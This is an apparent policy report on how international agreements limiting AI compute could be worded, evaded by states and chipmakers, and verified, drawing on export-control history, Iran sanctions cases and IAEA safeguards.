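The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory", which was an ambiguous phrase. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which may or may not have counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought that this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. A maximum distance in kilometres would have prevented much of the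 argument. The case also shows that a government may use an unclear phrase to test what its rival will tolerate.

Governments can also mislead others while faithfully following their own interpretation. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, and Congress insisted that tests comply with the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules. It often approved a test because a component had too little power to work as a real missile defence, which outsiders might not be able to observe. The rules were classified, so Soviet lawyers had not seen them. A ministry could similarly write secret guidance on which clusters count as training hardware, follow it carefully, and still appear to the verifier to be hiding the clusters it left out.

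Clear wording does not guarantee that states will report. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires its parties to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Four years after it was signed, only about half had fully complied. Experts appointed by the parties found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. A compute agreement might have the same problem in countries where the government has no register of data centres.

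Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think that Chayes and Chayes and others with similar views underestimate deliberate cheating. They argue that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway. An orchestra that stops rehearsing and chooses easier music may make no more mistakes, but that does not prove rehearsals are useless. Treaties that require more give states a stronger incentive to cheat, so on this view they need stronger enforcement.

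Downs and colleagues also deny that ambiguity explains the most serious violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but its parties also deliberately violated its limits on shipbuilding. In world trade, few governments claimed that European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta resulted from confusion about what other countries expected.

Both explanations could apply to compute. If a state omits a hospital from its declaration because nobody knew whether to count the hospital's server processors, that fits Chayes and Chayes's account. But a state that leaves out 100,000 accelerators has almost certainly not misread the text. An agreement that limited frontier AI would also demand a great deal of states, so the incentives to cheat that Downs and colleagues describe would be strong.

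Their argument still gives drafters a reason to be precise, because clear duties are easier to enforce. For more than 20 years, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 governments began to require tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which stop seawater from mixing with oil. Tanker owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Downs and colleagues attribute much of this success to the threat that ports would detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost a ship's operator about $20,000 a day. Port officials could use that threat because checking a certificate is much easier than proving what a ship did at sea. A compute agreement would likewise be easier to enforce if the duty to declare a machine depended on the machine itself rather than on how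 somebody used it.

### Uneven practice in export control

EU countries apply the same regulation on dual-use exports in different ways. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2021), concludes that real convergence between them has always been elusive. They make different goods and have different historical, political and economic ties with the countries that buy them, so they view the same sale differently. A policy brief from the CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, finds that under the previous regulation each country had its own administrative and substantive approach, and that differing requirements for catch-alls left member states vulnerable to circumvention.

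An exporter cannot discover these differences by reading the regulation. According to Global Trade Review's *New EU dual-use goods regulations present headache for exporters*, a company that deals with several member states has to know each regulator, how it interprets the rules, and whether the country tends to impose catch-alls on the kind of product the company makes. The European Commission and the member states have tried to help with a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). It lists the countries that have extended the catch-all to cases of suspicion, but does not specify how much suspicion officials in each country require. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation to identify its shortcomings.

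EU countries share legislation and a court, but parties to a compute agreement might have neither. Two honest governments with identical clusters could therefore submit different declarations under an end-use clause, and a verifier comparing them would struggle to tell an unusual interpretation from evasion.

American practice creates further doubt, since the Entity List warning in BIS's May 2025 statement did not depend on a violation. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace*, a law firm's client note, notes that this threatens companies that lack the knowledge needed for a violation, and advises companies to observe the spirit of the controls as well as the letter. A company has no reliable way to confirm that it has observed the spirit. BIS also published a list of warning signs it described as incomplete. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations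 for Companies* explains that these documents are not regulations but still set new expectations about what companies should find out, and that a lack of diligence may count against a company in an enforcement case.

Clear technical parameters still leave doubt if the law also depends on a chip's history. BIS announced in the same month that Chinese chips meeting the parameters of 3A090, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, had probably been designed or produced in breach of American export rules. Anyone in the world who used such a chip without authorisation therefore risked a penalty. A buyer can establish the chip's TPP from its specifications, but it has to ask its supplier whether other companies obtained American licences at earlier stages to find out whether it may use the chip. An agreement that exempted chips already declared by another state would create a similar problem, because the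 owner would depend on somebody else's records.

BIS may see some advantage in this uncertainty, since a nervous company will turn away more doubtful customers. Unlike those companies, a state negotiating a treaty can refuse to be bound, and it would have little reason to accept a rule that let a rival punish it for a declaration that met every written requirement.

### Ways to reduce the doubt

The parties could publish interpretive notes, for example one stating that all buildings on a single campus count as one location. Treaties often give one of their own bodies the power to interpret the text, because formal amendments are slow and a dissatisfied party can block them. The International Monetary Fund used this power to decide that it could make access to its money depend on a member's economic performance. States might hesitate to let a compute body settle questions that important. They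 could demand a veto over each note, but then the notes would be almost as hard to agree on as amendments. Notes also accumulate, and officials eventually need expert help to read them.

A state could get a more specific answer from an advance ruling, by describing some hardware to the verifier before the deadline and asking whether it must be declared. American exporters can already ask BIS to classify a product. A ruling would protect the state only if it bound the verifier, and only for as long as the hardware matched the description. Published rulings would also help other states by turning part of a standard into a rule.

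The verifier would need enough technical staff to answer in time, and the agreement would have to specify what happens if it does not. A state would also have to reveal some information when it asks. It could limit this by describing "4,000 accelerators, each with a TPP of 8,000, on one network" without naming the owner or the place. That description would be enough for an aggregate-capacity clause. Under an end-use clause, the state would also have to explain what the owner did with the chips, which may be the most sensitive fact about them.

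With an individual notice, the authority acts first. SIPRI explains that Article 10 of the EU regulation lets one member state impose a catch-all based on another's national list by informing exporters that they need a licence. An exporter that receives such a notice knows it needs a licence, but other companies with similar goods don't find out unless the authority publishes the notice. If a compute agreement let the verifier name clusters in this way, the duty to declare them could begin on a future date, so that earlier failure to declare them would not count as a breach. However, sending the notice could reveal how the verifier had found the cluster.

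A safe harbour is a promise that the authority will not treat certain conduct as a violation or will not punish it. BIS promised, for example, not to take enforcement action against companies that obtained the Chinese chips solely to analyse their technical capabilities. The word "solely" reintroduces a test of purpose. The prohibition also remained, since BIS promised only not to enforce it against these companies.

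A compute agreement could protect a state that calculated TPP from a manufacturer's published figures and later found they were wrong. It could also tolerate small errors, such as 0.5% of a declared total. That would excuse an error of 50 accelerators for a state with 10,000, but 5,000 for a state with a million, enough for a substantial hidden cluster. The tolerance would therefore also need an absolute limit.

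The parties could also give states time to correct omissions without penalty. Treaties often have transition periods, and the first compute declaration would probably contain the most mistakes, since ministries and companies would still be learning the rules. But a dishonest state could leave out a cluster and "correct" its declaration only when inspectors came close to finding it.

Suppose a state gains 20 units of advantage from hiding a cluster, faces a penalty worth 100 and has a 30% chance of being caught. Its expected penalty is 30, so hiding the cluster is not worthwhile. If it can halve the penalty by correcting its declaration after the verifier has asked about the site, its expected penalty falls to 15 and hiding the cluster becomes worthwhile. The period for penalty-free corrections should therefore end for any site as soon as the verifier asks about it. States would then have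 a reason to look for their own mistakes early, though an honest state that was slow to find one would lose its protection.

### Declaring too much

A government that is unsure what an agreement covers may declare everything that might be covered. This looks safer if it faces a penalty for omitting a cluster but none for including an unnecessary one. Companies have the same incentive when they report to their ministry. The hospital with the server processors might appear in the national declaration only because nobody wanted to take responsibility for leaving it out.

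The harm is much greater for a military laboratory or a company with an unreleased chip. A declaration could reveal where an intelligence agency does its computing, or tell competitors how many accelerators a company has and how fast they are. A state can correct an omission later, but it cannot make the location of a facility secret again once a rival knows it. Over-declaration also affects careful states most, because they would expose hardware they had no duty to declare while less scrupulous states interpreted every doubtful term in their own favour.

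An end-use clause covering hardware that companies "may" use for training gives states the strongest incentive to declare too much, because almost any data centre could fall within it. An aggregate-capacity clause creates this incentive mainly near its threshold and where it is unclear which chips belong to the same set. A closed list creates the weakest incentive, although vague exceptions strengthen it.

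The agreement could let a state declare a cluster in stages when it is unclear whether the duty to declare applies. The state would first report only the cluster's existence and approximate capacity. It would provide the address, serial numbers and operator only if the verifier ruled that the duty applied. Even the first report would reveal to other parties that the cluster existed, and for some military sites that might be the fact the government most wanted to hide.

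## How each kind of rule can be avoided

A government can keep a cluster out of its declaration lawfully, by arranging its hardware so that the agreement does not cover the cluster, or it can breach the agreement by leaving out a cluster that is covered. Tax lawyers draw the same distinction between avoidance and evasion. The verifier knows equally little about the hardware in both cases, but only a breach allows the other parties to accuse the state, demand an inspection or impose whatever penalty the agreement provides. If the avoidance is lawful, they can only complain or try to change the rule.

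The same conduct can comply with one rule and breach another. A government that knowingly leaves the cloud company's 4,000 unlisted accelerators out of its declaration complies with a list of product names but breaches an aggregate-capacity clause with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Under an end-use clause, the omission becomes a breach only once the company trains a large model and the deadline for reporting the change has passed.

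Under a broader rule, a government has to break the agreement to keep the chips secret, and some governments will not take that risk. The rule does not make the chips any easier to find, so a government that was always prepared to cheat loses only the excuse that the text did not cover them if somebody finds them.

### Chips built around the American list

NVIDIA has designed three products for China that fell outside successive versions of the US export entry 3A090.

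In August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS turned this into a general rule on 7 October. The original 3A090 covered a chip only if its processing figure, calculated in essentially the same way as TPP, was at least 4,800 and its total transfer rate to and from other chips was at least 600 gigabytes per second, thresholds that the A100 only just met.

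NVIDIA could therefore take a chip outside the entry by lowering either of the two figures, and it lowered the transfer rate. The A800, which appeared in November 2022, was an A100 with a slower link to other chips. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was an H100 with the same change.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips, gigabytes per second | Within the 2022 entry | Within the 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
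| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower link was a disadvantage for training large models, but engineers could partly make up for it with better software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

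In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old paragraph and its four subdivisions with two simpler ones. The new text dropped the transfer rate and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, as the entry still does. The A800 and H800 had kept the TPP of the chips they replaced, so the new rule covered both. It was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told NVIDIA that the licence requirement already applied to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

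NVIDIA then built the H20 around the new parameters, with a TPP just under one limit and a performance density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 that another test requires. Because the rules no longer considered the transfer rate, NVIDIA gave the H20 the same 900-gigabyte link as the H100. The H20 also has more memory than the original H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and its memory is about a fifth faster. It has only 15% of the H100's computing power, which makes it poor for training. But a chip that generates text for users often spends more time reading from memory than calculating, so the H20 was well suited to running trained models.

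The government's notice to NVIDIA in April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had removed link speed from the general rule 18 months earlier, and now brought it back in a notice to one company. The January 2026 licensing rule made it possible to license exports to China of chips as powerful as the H200, but the November 2026 rule tightened restrictions on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

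NVIDIA broke no rule by selling the A800, H800 or H20 while they were outside the controls. If a declaration agreement had used the same parameters, a state that bought these chips could also have left them out of its declaration without breaking a rule.

### Iran's purchases below the nuclear thresholds

A buyer can also avoid a list without a manufacturer's help by choosing existing goods that fall just short of its thresholds. In 2010, UN Security Council Resolution 1929 tightened sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The sanctions covered items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists and "any further items" that a state determined could contribute to work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water.

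The UN Panel of Experts (2011) examined a shipment that it found was prohibited only under this extra clause. In December 2010 South Korean authorities, acting on intelligence, stopped three crates containing 288 rolls of phosphor bronze wire mesh at Seoul's airport. The crates were travelling from China to Turkey, but investigators traced the recipient to an Iranian company. The panel agreed with South Korea that the mesh did not meet the specification on the list, but concluded that it was still prohibited because, with further work, it could contribute to heavy-water activities.

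An official of the Zangger Committee told the panel that 90% of Iran's procurement was below the thresholds for controlled goods. Some important goods were not on the lists at all, including three of the ten items the panel considered critical for Iran's centrifuges. The panel also observed that Iran was increasingly seeking the technology and know-how to make controlled goods at home. A list of finished AI chips would leave a similar gap, because a state could import unlisted equipment and make its own chips.

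The 90% figure appears again in the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014). Only three of the 30 cases it covers involved listed goods, and states had stopped the other 27 shipments under catch-all provisions on end use or end user. Neither figure reliably measures how much Iran bought in this way. The panel gave no basis for the official's estimate, and the 30 cases are those that governments had intelligence about, acted on and chose to report. Unlisted goods also have many ordinary uses, so some of the 27 shipments may have been legitimate.

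In two of the cases, the goods could possibly be upgraded. One case involved several hundred inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. These inverters could run at up to 400 hertz and were not on the list. Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 hertz. Several experts told the panel that upgrading some of the inverters would not be technically difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. The other case involved machine tools with one computer-controlled rotating axis, when the list covered only tools with two or more. The company said new software could raise the number to three.

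An AI chip could present the same problem if its manufacturer limited its speed with software. Drafters would need to specify whether an entry covers a chip based on its speed when it leaves the factory or the speed it could reach. The nuclear list addresses this for aluminium by covering alloys "capable of" a certain strength, before or after heat treatment. That wording covered one of the three listed shipments in the 2014 report, a set of 21 aluminium cylinders, even though the cylinders were below that strength when shipped.

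The UN Panel of Experts treated catch-all controls as necessary but hard to apply. After the mesh case, it stressed the need for vigilance over them. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2013) recommended that the sanctions committee encourage states to watch for unlisted goods and pay attention to end uses and end users, but acknowledged that this was difficult for states that wanted to keep up legitimate trade with Iran. A year later, the panel found that authorities were having increasing trouble connecting unlisted goods with a forbidden purpose or buyer, possibly because Iran had become better at hiding its purchases.

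The sanctions also listed 78 organisations whose assets states had to freeze. States had to do the same to organisations "owned or controlled by" those on the list, but the panel thought the phrase was ambiguous enough to let Iran move its purchasing to other organisations. Within a year, a listed shipping company's vessels had new names, flags and registered owners. The panel's remedy was to list the ships by their International Maritime Organization numbers, which never change. A list of chip names has the same weakness as a list of ship names, since a manufacturer can sell a slightly altered chip under a new name.

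### Amending the list, and the loss in the meantime

The parties can amend a closed list, but amendments can take time. BIS took about a year to bring the A800 and H800 within its entry. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI work, she would control it the next day. The H20 nevertheless required no licence until April 2025, and NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before it received notice of the requirement.

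BIS can also change its rules on its own, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on an amendment. Any party that held many unlisted chips would have a reason to delay the amendment.

When companies asked for more time to prepare for new export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that postponing the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. In 2023 it allowed 30 days to prepare for most provisions.

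Stockpiling matters less under a declaration agreement than under export controls, because a new export rule cannot bring back chips that have already left the country, while a duty to declare can apply to everything a state holds. If the parties add the H800 to their list and the amendment covers existing hardware, each state has to declare the H800s it bought years earlier. The parties could also require each state to report what it held on the day the amendment was first proposed, so that states would gain nothing by selling or moving chips during the negotiations.

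An amendment cannot undo what a state did with the chips while they were unlisted. If a state ran 10,000 H800s at half their peak speed for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, they would perform

$$10{,}000 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \times 31.5 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. That exceeds the 10<sup>26</sup> at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. The other parties would eventually learn about the 10,000 chips, but by then the state would have the model and could copy it.

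### A purpose that can change

Redesigning a chip does not avoid an end-use clause, because the clause covers an A800 that trains a model just as it would an A100. The clause is weak because it relies on the state's account of what the hardware is for. Suppose the cloud company switches its accelerators to model training in March and back in June. An inspector who examines the chips in July cannot tell that they were used for training, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

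If the state knew about the training and denied it, it breached the agreement by making a false declaration. If its declaration was true in February and it failed to report the change, it is in breach only if the agreement required an update. An annual declaration could lawfully omit the training if it covered only how companies were using their hardware on 31 December, but not if it covered every use during the year.

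Unclear definitions also make the clause easier to avoid. If it covers "training", a company may say it was only adjusting an existing model, and the text may not specify whether that counts as training.

The Iranian cases show what evidence it can take to disprove a stated purpose. The UN Panel of Experts' 2013 report describes an order for 1,767 valves for a heavy-water reactor at Arak, placed partly in Germany using false end-user documents. About two-thirds of the valves reportedly reached the company building the reactor. The goods were evidence of their purpose, because one group of 856 valves had several features consistent with use in such a reactor, including parts specified to a standard for nuclear power stations. The panel later obtained a document from the court proceedings that contained detailed technical parameters for the reactor complex and an instruction to define the project's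 owner as a chemical and petrochemical company.

In other cases the panel's only evidence was an unlikely explanation from the buyer. One stated use for carbon fibre, which Iran used in some centrifuges, was reinforcing concrete. Builders more commonly use glass fibre for this because it is cheaper, but choosing the more expensive material does not prove that the buyer was lying.

Accelerators are even weaker evidence of intended use than carbon fibre. A company can train a model on ordinary H100s, and it could plausibly be using them to recommend videos instead. Unless someone inside the company talks or the verifier obtains its records, the verifier can usually say only that the cluster *could* have trained a model.

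Export officials do not always need more than that. They stopped the 27 unlisted shipments based on intelligence, although the panel found little to connect most of them with prohibited activities. But a verifier that accused a state of a false declaration would have to persuade the other parties, and the accused state would demand to see the evidence.

The agreement could require operators to keep records of what large clusters did, and treat any cluster without adequate records as declarable. A state that did not declare such a cluster and could not produce its records would then be in breach, even if nobody could prove what the cluster had done. Companies would probably object because the records could expose their commercial plans.

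### Dividing hardware below a capacity threshold

An owner can't avoid an aggregate-capacity clause by renaming a chip or misdescribing its purpose, but can try to keep each set of chips below the threshold. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that owners could get around thresholds based only on processing speed by dividing their hardware, and proposed adding a memory threshold. Rahman works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one version of the institute's draft agreement already includes a memory criterion.

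Whether dividing hardware is lawful depends on how the agreement defines a set. If a set means the chips in one building, a company can lawfully avoid the duty by spreading its chips over several buildings, even if they all work on the same model. Under the workload test in the institute's draft, the same chips form one cluster, and a state that does not register them is in breach.

Banking law deals with splitting more directly. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. A compute agreement could similarly forbid states and companies from dividing hardware to stay below the threshold, but the verifier would have to prove that this was the motive. A university with 10 H100s in each of two buildings, for example, may have divided them only because the first building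 ran out of space.

The parties could instead define the set as all the chips one owner has, or all the chips in the country. Moving chips between buildings would not reduce the total, although an owner-based rule would need to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one owner. But somebody would have to count the small holdings that the threshold was meant to exempt.

A memory threshold would also cover more sets of chips like the H20, whose low TPP understates its value for running models, but it would bring more hardware that is harmless into the declaration.

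### Costs, traces and breach

| | Closed list | End-use clause | Aggregate-capacity clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical avoidance | Making or buying hardware just outside an entry | Misstating the purpose, or changing it later | Keeping each set below the threshold |
| Cost | Design work and weaker chips | Very little | Slower work and more sites to run |
| Traces | Often public, in product specifications and sales | Mainly the operator's records and staff | Purchases, contracts and connections at several sites |
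| Breach of the agreement | No | Yes, if the declaration is false or a required update is missing | Depends on how the agreement defines a set |

The manufacturer bears most of the cost of avoiding a list. It has to design another product and may lose the market for it when officials change the rule. NVIDIA lost its market this way after the April 2025 notice and took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders. Customers only have to buy the new chip and accept weaker performance. A state with its own chip designers can avoid a list more easily than one that depends on what foreign companies choose to sell.

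Avoidance is also easiest to see under a closed list. NVIDIA advertised the A800 and published its specifications, so BIS could see what the company had done without an investigation. Avoidance is harder to see when a company designs a chip for its own use and never sells it. Even when the avoidance is visible, the other parties have no breach to complain about.

Under an end-use clause the position is almost the reverse. A false statement about a cluster costs next to nothing and is a clear breach, but the verifier will seldom have the evidence to prove it. The penalty would need to be high to compensate. If a state gains 20 units of advantage from a false statement and has a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty has to exceed 400 units before honesty pays:

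$$20 \div 0.05 = 400.$$

If the chance of exposure were 50%, any penalty above 40 would be enough. The numbers are invented, but governments are unlikely to accept very heavy penalties where they may honestly disagree about what a purpose is.

Dividing hardware is more expensive than misstating its purpose, because the operator loses some of the efficiency of a single large cluster. It also requires more buildings, suppliers and employees, any of which may provide evidence. A verifier that finds one small set of hardware still has to show that it belongs with others, unless the agreement requires the state to declare small sets too.

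States can combine these approaches. The Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* summarises a later UN panel report on networks that bought goods for Iran's nuclear programme. The networks sought goods just below the control thresholds and falsified the end use of goods that were on the lists. The lists did not cover goods below the thresholds, but they made the false end-use claims easier to punish, because sellers needed permission to export listed goods whatever the stated end use.

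## How verifiers check that a declaration is complete

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on what a state reported and a search for large clusters and uses that it left out. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false training report but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden building, the state will use the building, and its overall risk of exposure will be about 20%. A state could also split its cheating between declared and hidden sites. Suppose each check looks only for violations that involve at least 10,000 chips. The state could use 6,000 chips in declared data centres for unreported work and hide another 6,000 elsewhere, and neither check would detect them. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one, which would be 5,000 chips here.

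A hidden building is evidence of a breach only if the state had a duty to declare what is inside. The objectives of IAEA inspectors, for example, depend on what a state's agreement covers. The usual type, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, applies to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state or under its control, so one of the inspectors' objectives is to detect undeclared nuclear material anywhere in the country (IAEA, 2014). Three states had a narrower type of agreement that covered only specified items. There, inspectors aimed only to detect diversion of the specified material and misuse of the specified facilities and equipment.

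A compute verifier with a closed list of chips would be in much the same position as the IAEA in those three states. A broader clause would be closer to a comprehensive agreement, but "all nuclear material" is easier to apply than most broad clauses because an inspector can measure whether a sample contains uranium or plutonium, whatever its owner intends to do with it.

### How the IAEA looks for omissions

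In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear establishment alongside its declared one. This led the IAEA to reform its safeguards, and in March 1995 its Board reiterated that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete, according to the IAEA (2013).

For each state with a safeguards agreement, a group of IAEA staff does a consistency analysis, comparing the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other information, including open sources and third-party reports. The IAEA expected the overwhelming majority of the information to keep coming from the states themselves and its own inspections. For states with comprehensive agreements, the staff also work out the technical routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. A compute verifier could do the same for accelerators, which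 a state can import, make or divert from a declared data centre.

This analysis uses reports made under the Additional Protocol's two annexes. Sevini and colleagues explain that comparing these reports with a state's declared nuclear programme may reveal that the state is buying or making more than the programme needs. Suppose country A reports that it exported 12 reactor pumps to country B. The IAEA asks B to confirm the imports, and B confirms nine. Either A's report is wrong or B has three pumps it has not acknowledged. Now suppose that B confirms all 12, but its declared reactors need only four. The two reports match, but the IAEA still has a reason to ask what the other eight are for.

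Both discrepancies could be innocent. A shipment may have left in December and arrived in January, or B may keep a lot of spares. The IAEA asks for clarification, and if the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors may need to visit under the Additional Protocol's provisions for "complementary access". The IAEA says the Protocol aims to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, thought that the reassurance anyone could draw from an inspection that found nothing depended on information and access.

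Matching exports with imports can miss equipment. Country A reports its pump exports only if it has a duty to, and in May 2023 a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries. There is no export report to compare for equipment missing from Annex II or for pumps that B makes itself. A and B could also agree to keep a sale quiet, and their reports would still match.

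Verifiers would depend heavily on paperwork for chips, more than they do for nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders. Many nuclear inspections also depend on the link between radiation and the chemistry of uranium or plutonium. A crate of accelerators gives off nothing that distinguishes it from a crate of ordinary computer parts.

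### A balance for listed chips

Suppose an agreement lists a particular accelerator. Since the chip first went on sale, a state has imported 50,000 of them, made 20,000 under licence, exported 5,000 and retired 3,000. It should therefore have

$$50{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 3{,}000 = 62{,}000.$$

The state declares 60,500, so it has 1,500 chips to explain. (These figures are invented. If the count began later, the verifier would also need to add the number of chips the state already had on the starting date.)

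Each term needs its own records, and a dishonest state could attack any of them:

| Term | Chips | Records needed | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 50,000 | Other states' export filings, invoices and shipping papers | Smuggled chips appear as exports to another country |
| Made at home | 20,000 | Production, testing and packaging records from factories | The state may control the factory and its records |
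| Exported | 5,000 | Export filings, confirmed by the importing states | A false export removes hidden chips from the expected total |
| Retired | 3,000 | Serial numbers and proof of destruction | A chip reported as scrap may still work |
| Declared | 60,500 | Inventory logs and counts at each site | Inspectors may count replicas |

BIS already holds some of these records, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes them. The licence applications and export filings show quantities and end users, but they add up shipments over time and do not show what a data centre holds today. American record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, though data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year. The United States could therefore supply much of the import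 term for other countries, but would find it harder to supply the final count.

Avellar and Grunewald do not think anyone could follow the paperwork for every chip, because the few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. They propose tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building. They also give document checks a low rating for effectiveness, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure ownership structures.

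Physical counts can also mislead. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether machines run and examine the stickers for signs of tampering.

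Inspectors would not need to test every machine to catch a fraud like this. Suppose the state hides 1,500 chips, puts replicas in their place and declares the full 62,000. If inspectors test 100 at random, the chance that they find at least one replica is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{60{,}500}{62{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.91.$$

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss remote location checks. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Both methods test whether declared chips are where the state says they are. They give no information about chips the state did not declare, so the verifier also needs the expected total.

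A gap in the balance can also come from honest mistakes, so it doesn't prove cheating. Suppose the import figure could be wrong by 1%, the production and export figures by 2% each, and the figure for retired chips by 20%, because companies throw away broken hardware without reporting it. The largest possible errors are then 500, 400, 100 and 600 chips respectively, or 1,600 in total, which is enough to explain the whole gap of 1,500. For the same reason, a cluster of up to 1,600 chips could go undetected even if the balance showed no gap. Serial numbers would help a great deal, because the verifier could identify the missing chips and ask their last known owners about them.

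The gap is only 2.4% of the expected total, but it would matter under a strict agreement. If the chips are H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 1,500 of them would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft prohibits training, in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}500 \times 1{,}980 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5} \approx 673{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

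or just under eight days.

A balance for one country can also miss smuggled chips. If a dealer in a third country legally imports 2,000 chips and smuggles them into the state, the state's expected total remains 62,000, so the state can omit all 2,000 from its declaration without creating a gap. The shortfall appears in the dealer's country. The verifier therefore needs a balance for every country the chips pass through, and a trading hub outside the agreement would be an obvious route for smugglers.

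### Why a purpose cannot be balanced

No verifier could draw up this balance for "anything used for AI". A customs form records the type and number of items in a shipment, but customs officers don't know whether the buyer will use the chips to train a model, recommend videos or both. The chips' manufacturer knows even less. The 2,000 accelerators that the cloud company switches between model training and other work would enter and leave the total without being moved. The term for retired chips would have to include working hardware that now does something else. Since laptops and phones can also run AI models, the expected total might include most of the computers in the country.

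Even researchers who want a verifier to account for all hardware above a threshold begin by narrowing the kinds of hardware they consider. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight proposals by whether they keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, keep new chips from escaping control or find hidden chips. The paper covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors, and leaves to further research whether people could use those to break an agreement. This limit makes the count possible, but the count would not cover a state that managed to train a large model on gaming hardware.

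An aggregate-capacity clause works better than a test of purpose because officials can add up the TPP that enters and leaves a country, though they still have to decide which chips to count. However, holdings below the clause's threshold could also explain a gap in the balance. Suppose all the chips in the balance are H100s and the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. The missing 1,500 could be in 94 separate places with no more than 16 in each, and the state would not have to declare any of them. To distinguish this from one hidden cluster, the verifier would need records of holdings that the threshold was meant to exempt. The verifier avoids this problem if an entry on a closed list covers every chip of a given type, however few are in one place.

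### Following chips or searching for buildings

To find omissions, a verifier could also search for secret data centres or track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking the chips would work better.

Their main reason is that a state can divide a large training run among smaller sites. If a run needs 100,000 H100s, 20 data centres with 5,000 each might do it, at some cost in efficiency. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the 10 megawatts at which BIS tells exporters to look more closely, and the world already has around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in which a state could put such a cluster. The sites would also become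 less conspicuous over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continued for three years, the same capacity would need about a quarter of the power:

$$6 \div 1.6^3 \approx 1.5 \text{ megawatts}.$$

Scher and Thiergart point out that most data centres have little to do with AI. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data centre power went to other work, though that share has probably fallen since 2024. Some of the buildings run classified government networks. An inspector who got into one would still have to find out whether it contained AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the chips themselves may be easier. This is practical because fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced chips.

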